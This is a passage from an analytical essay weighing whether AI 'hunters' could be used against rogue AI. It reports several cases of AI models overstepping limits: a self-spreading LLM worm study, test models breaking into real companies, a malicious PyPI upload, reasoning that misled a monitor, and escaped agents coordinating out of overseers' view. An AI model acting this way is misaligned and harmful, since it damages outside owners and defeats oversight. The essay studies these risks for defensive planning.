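This would fit badly with Vermeer's suggested order, which is to use AI tools first and then shut down the internet to contain whatever is left. The shutdown would cut a centrally run hunter off from most of its targets. A hunter that carried everything it needed could continue, but might no longer receive an order to stop.

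### The wider case for defensive AI

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that AI with superhuman abilities could emerge within a few years. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* suggested that non-profit laboratories in several countries work together on defences against rogue AI, with democratic oversight and no single point of failure.

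Such a network would avoid the weakness of Hajime, where one person's signing key controls everything. But if each laboratory could release a hunter by itself, more people could release one by mistake. Requiring several laboratories to agree would reduce that risk but take longer.

*National and International Security in an AGI Context* (Bengio, 2024) describes how an AI whose main goal was its own preservation could spread copies of itself across poorly secured computers worldwide. An AI sent to hunt it would face this kind of target. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists this loss of control as one of three global dangers, along with destructive chaos caused by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones. Using a hunter AI could add to the last danger, because a government able to enter almost any computer in the world would have gained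 a great deal of power.

His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* shows why defence could be valuable even if nobody knows how likely a rogue AI is. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous AI appears by the probability that existing defences then fail. If the defences' chance of success rose from 50% to 75%, the total risk would halve, however likely a dangerous AI was to appear. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, adds that stopping an AI when it tries to do harm would also protect against an obedient AI working for a criminal or a hostile state.

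*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" that organisations would install in their own equipment, without breaking into anyone else's computer. For example, a model trained on an electricity grid's normal readings could detect an unfamiliar program running at a substation before it damaged anything. Nouri also wants these defenders secured against tampering, because they would run deep inside critical systems.

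This is much easier to justify than a hunter, since the owner chooses to install it and can remove it. But it would not reach the poorly secured machines where Bengio expects copies to hide, because their owners would not install it.

### An AI-driven worm in a laboratory

AI can already meet the first of RAND's requirements to a considerable extent. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm around a large language model, the kind of AI used in chatbots. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, but this one examined each machine, devised an attack for it and tried another if that failed. Anyone can download the model, which dates from 2025 and ran on a single powerful graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI uses.

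The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and small connected devices. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network, so it was much slower than Mirai.

The test conditions favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, none ran defensive software, and each could reach all the others. The worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs, which may have made the worm faster than one relying on stolen hardware. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm set up its model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

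Guan and colleagues' worm adapted well, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a hunter. Welchia could only follow its author's instructions, whereas this worm could even exploit flaws that became public after its model was trained, after reading published descriptions of them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 such attempts.

Only 44% of the AI's attempts to take over a machine worked, but other copies kept trying the difficult machines. More computing power would have allowed more attempts, which gives some support to the idea that an AI hunting rogue AI would have an advantage if it had plenty of computing power.

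The results are less encouraging for complete clean-up. After a week under very favourable conditions, the worm still did not fully control about ten of the 33 machines. A criminal would be satisfied with the rest, but a hunter that missed the rogue AI on ten machines would have to start again when it spread from them. Better models should miss fewer machines, because the most common cause of failure was faulty attack code, and models are getting better at writing attack code.

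Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their system to find and patch flaws before a worm arrives. An organisation could run it on its own network, where it could adapt as the worm does without breaking into other people's devices. Somebody would still have to check and install the patches. In Verizon's 2024 figures, organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, while attackers began exploiting newly published flaws after an average of five days.

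### Recognising the target

Welchia recognised Blaster by its file name. An AI hunting a rogue AI would need a much better test, because the rogue AI's files might be ordinary. Guan and colleagues did not alter the model in their worm, so anyone who had downloaded that model for normal use would have had the same files. A hunter that deleted every copy it found would mostly delete legitimate ones.

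An AI that had escaped from a company would be easier to identify if the company had never released the model, since nobody outside should have the model's files. Even then, the AI could alter or encrypt them.

The hunter could instead identify a rogue AI by its behaviour, such as breaking into machines and installing copies of itself, but hunters do this too. If two governments released hunters without telling each other, each hunter might treat the other as the rogue AI.

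### Keeping to permitted targets

A hunter that can recognise a rogue AI must also leave everything else alone. The best evidence on whether current agents would do so comes from accidents during tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported the first three in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth in September and examined the first three in detail.

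The four incidents involved seven test runs. In each run, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They also stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 made about 1,800 unsuccessful moves against its intended target, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. In its written reasoning the model recognised that the website was real, but assumed that it belonged to the exercise. Anthropic replayed the moment of decision with different information added:

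| Information added | Replays with any action against the company | Replays that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a clear prohibition from the operator stopped the attack completely. This supports giving a hunter an explicit list of permitted networks. The third row is more worrying, because a hunter is meant to enter machines without their owners' permission. Its operators would have to train it to ignore notices like the one in that row, so their list would be the main protection for everyone else.

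In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen outside systems ran it. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. An AI hunting rogue AI could reason the same way and decide that a clean machine was infected because its task was to find infections.

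One safeguard would be to have a second model confirm each target. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence without the earlier history, they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. But the second model should probably not see the first model's reasoning. A monitoring system that read that reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning misled the monitor too.

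An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. In most replays from that point, it continued.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it went on to break into somebody else's machine. DARPA wanted HACCS agents to shut down when they found no infection, and this case shows that an agent can break into the wrong machine if it tries to stop and can't.

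These were accidents in badly configured tests, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims of their own, worked together or hid what they had done. It also found that safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main attacks. An AI sent after rogue AI could not use safeguards that block hacking, though, because it would need to hack, and it could not be kept offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

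In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might do so less often on real systems.

A hunter would also consist of many copies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the findings of METR, an independent evaluator. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Copies that communicate can spread a mistaken decision, so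 testing one copy at a time would not be enough.

### Load and reversibility

A hunter would probably put much less load on networks than Welchia did. The AI-driven worm was slow because it needed hundreds of model calls for each target. If a hunter's model calls ran in its operators' data centres, most of the computing load would fall there.

Removing a rogue AI could still do serious damage. Vermeer assumes the most dangerous kind would be closely integrated with important systems. Deleting it from a computer that runs a water plant might stop the plant. The hunter's operators would know as little about that computer as TippingPoint did about the machines infected with Kraken.

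A more cautious hunter could first cut the rogue AI's connections and keep a copy of its files, so that the owner could inspect the machine and restore anything the hunter had removed by mistake. In the Emotet operation, the German police gave owners similar time to investigate. With a rogue AI, however, another copy might break in and restart the disconnected one.

### Stop commands and stolen keys

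Vermeer's concern about the kill switch applies to any command channel. A rogue AI that obtained a key that could only stop the hunters would be rid of them, but a key that could send them new instructions, as Hajime's can, would give it control of every machine they had entered. It would therefore be safer to use a separate key for stopping the hunters and to let no key change their instructions after release, although the operators could then not correct the hunters' mistakes.

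Another option is for each copy to delete itself unless it regularly receives signed permission to continue. An enemy could still defeat the hunters by blocking these messages, but the hunters would not keep running with no one in charge. The deadline could be only a few hours away, unlike Welchia's end date.

All of this assumes that the hunter cannot remove its own limits. Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its code several times, sometimes to get round security controls, so they relied only on barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. Nobody can set up such barriers on a stranger's computer, which is another reason to keep the hunter's reasoning in a data centre.

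They also checked each machine directly to see whether the worm had spread there, rather than trusting the worm's own records. The operators of a hunter would need equally independent evidence before believing its report that a machine was clean.

### Computers in other countries

Vermeer looked for measures the United States could take alone. But a hunter would enter computers in countries whose laws prohibit it, and American approval would not change those laws. An imminent catastrophe would make a plea of necessity much stronger than the Janitor's, but other governments' reactions would be the more urgent problem.

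A hunter AI that entered a military network could look like a foreign attack. Vermeer raises this danger for the nuclear option, where a misunderstanding would have far worse consequences, and concludes that governments should coordinate before a crisis. They could agree on which networks a hunter may enter and how to recognise it, though a recognisable hunter would also be easier for the rogue AI to spot.

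Without such an agreement, there might be no time to ask for permission. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants playing the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Few governments completed the legal arrangements for removing PlugX, even though it was not an emergency.

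### Reinfection

If a hunter removes a rogue AI but leaves the security hole, the machine can be reinfected, like a camera that restarts after catching Mirai, so the equation for restarting machines applies. Suppose each copy of the rogue AI would make a new copy every two days if all other machines were clean. Hunters that removed each copy within two days on average would eventually eliminate the rogue AI. If they took four days, half the machines would stay infected indefinitely, however many the hunters cleaned.

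Guan and colleagues note that surviving copies of their worm could retake cleaned machines, and that patching one flaw does not protect against everything else the worm might try. A hunter would have to find and repair every weakness the rogue AI could use, including weak passwords and bad settings that no patch corrects, and each additional repair could break something.

### A target that fights back

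The equations also assume that each side's speed stays constant. A rogue AI could study the first hunters it met, patch the security holes they used and use their methods to attack other machines. It could set up decoys to waste their time, or leave text designed to mislead the model that controls them. It might also keep copies on machines that are switched off, or stay quiet until the hunters had expired.

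Some of these tricks would also work for defenders, since decoys and misleading text can confuse a rogue AI. But defenders would have to guess where it would look, and it might encounter their trap only once. Police were able to practise on the real Retadup worm before sending its uninstall command because the worm responded the same way every time, whereas a rogue AI might respond differently each time.

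### When a hunter might be worth using

The best argument for hunters is that the alternatives could be worse. If a catastrophe were days away and copies of the AI were hidden on neglected machines worldwide, asking the owners would fail and court orders would take too long. RAND's other two options would cut off hospitals and power stations along with the AI. Breaking some thousands of computers would be minor by comparison. No vigilante in this history could make that argument, because Blaster and Mirai were expensive but survivable. A government could also test its hunter, staff a help line and compensate owners, which Welchia's author could not do.

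The case for sending an AI to hunt a rogue AI depends on the hunter having a good chance of winning. The hunter would have to exist before the emergency, because otherwise the rogue AI would have a large head start. But a hunter built in advance would be unusually dangerous if somebody stole it or its operators lost control of it. It would also be hard to test against a realistic opponent without building something close to a rogue AI.

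Cutting a rogue AI off from GPUs may achieve much of what sending another AI after it would, with less risk. In Guan and colleagues' design, copies on small devices had no model of their own and relied on infected machines with GPUs to do their reasoning. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network represented computers with GPUs. If a real rogue AI worked like this, losing access to GPUs would leave its copies on cameras and routers unable to plan new attacks. Many large collections of GPUs belong to companies that could search their own machines and switch off infected ones, so nobody would need to break in.

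This would not reach every copy, since people own millions of suitable GPUs, and future models may run well on ordinary computers. But it would leave far fewer machines for a hunter to enter, and governments could arrange it with the companies now.
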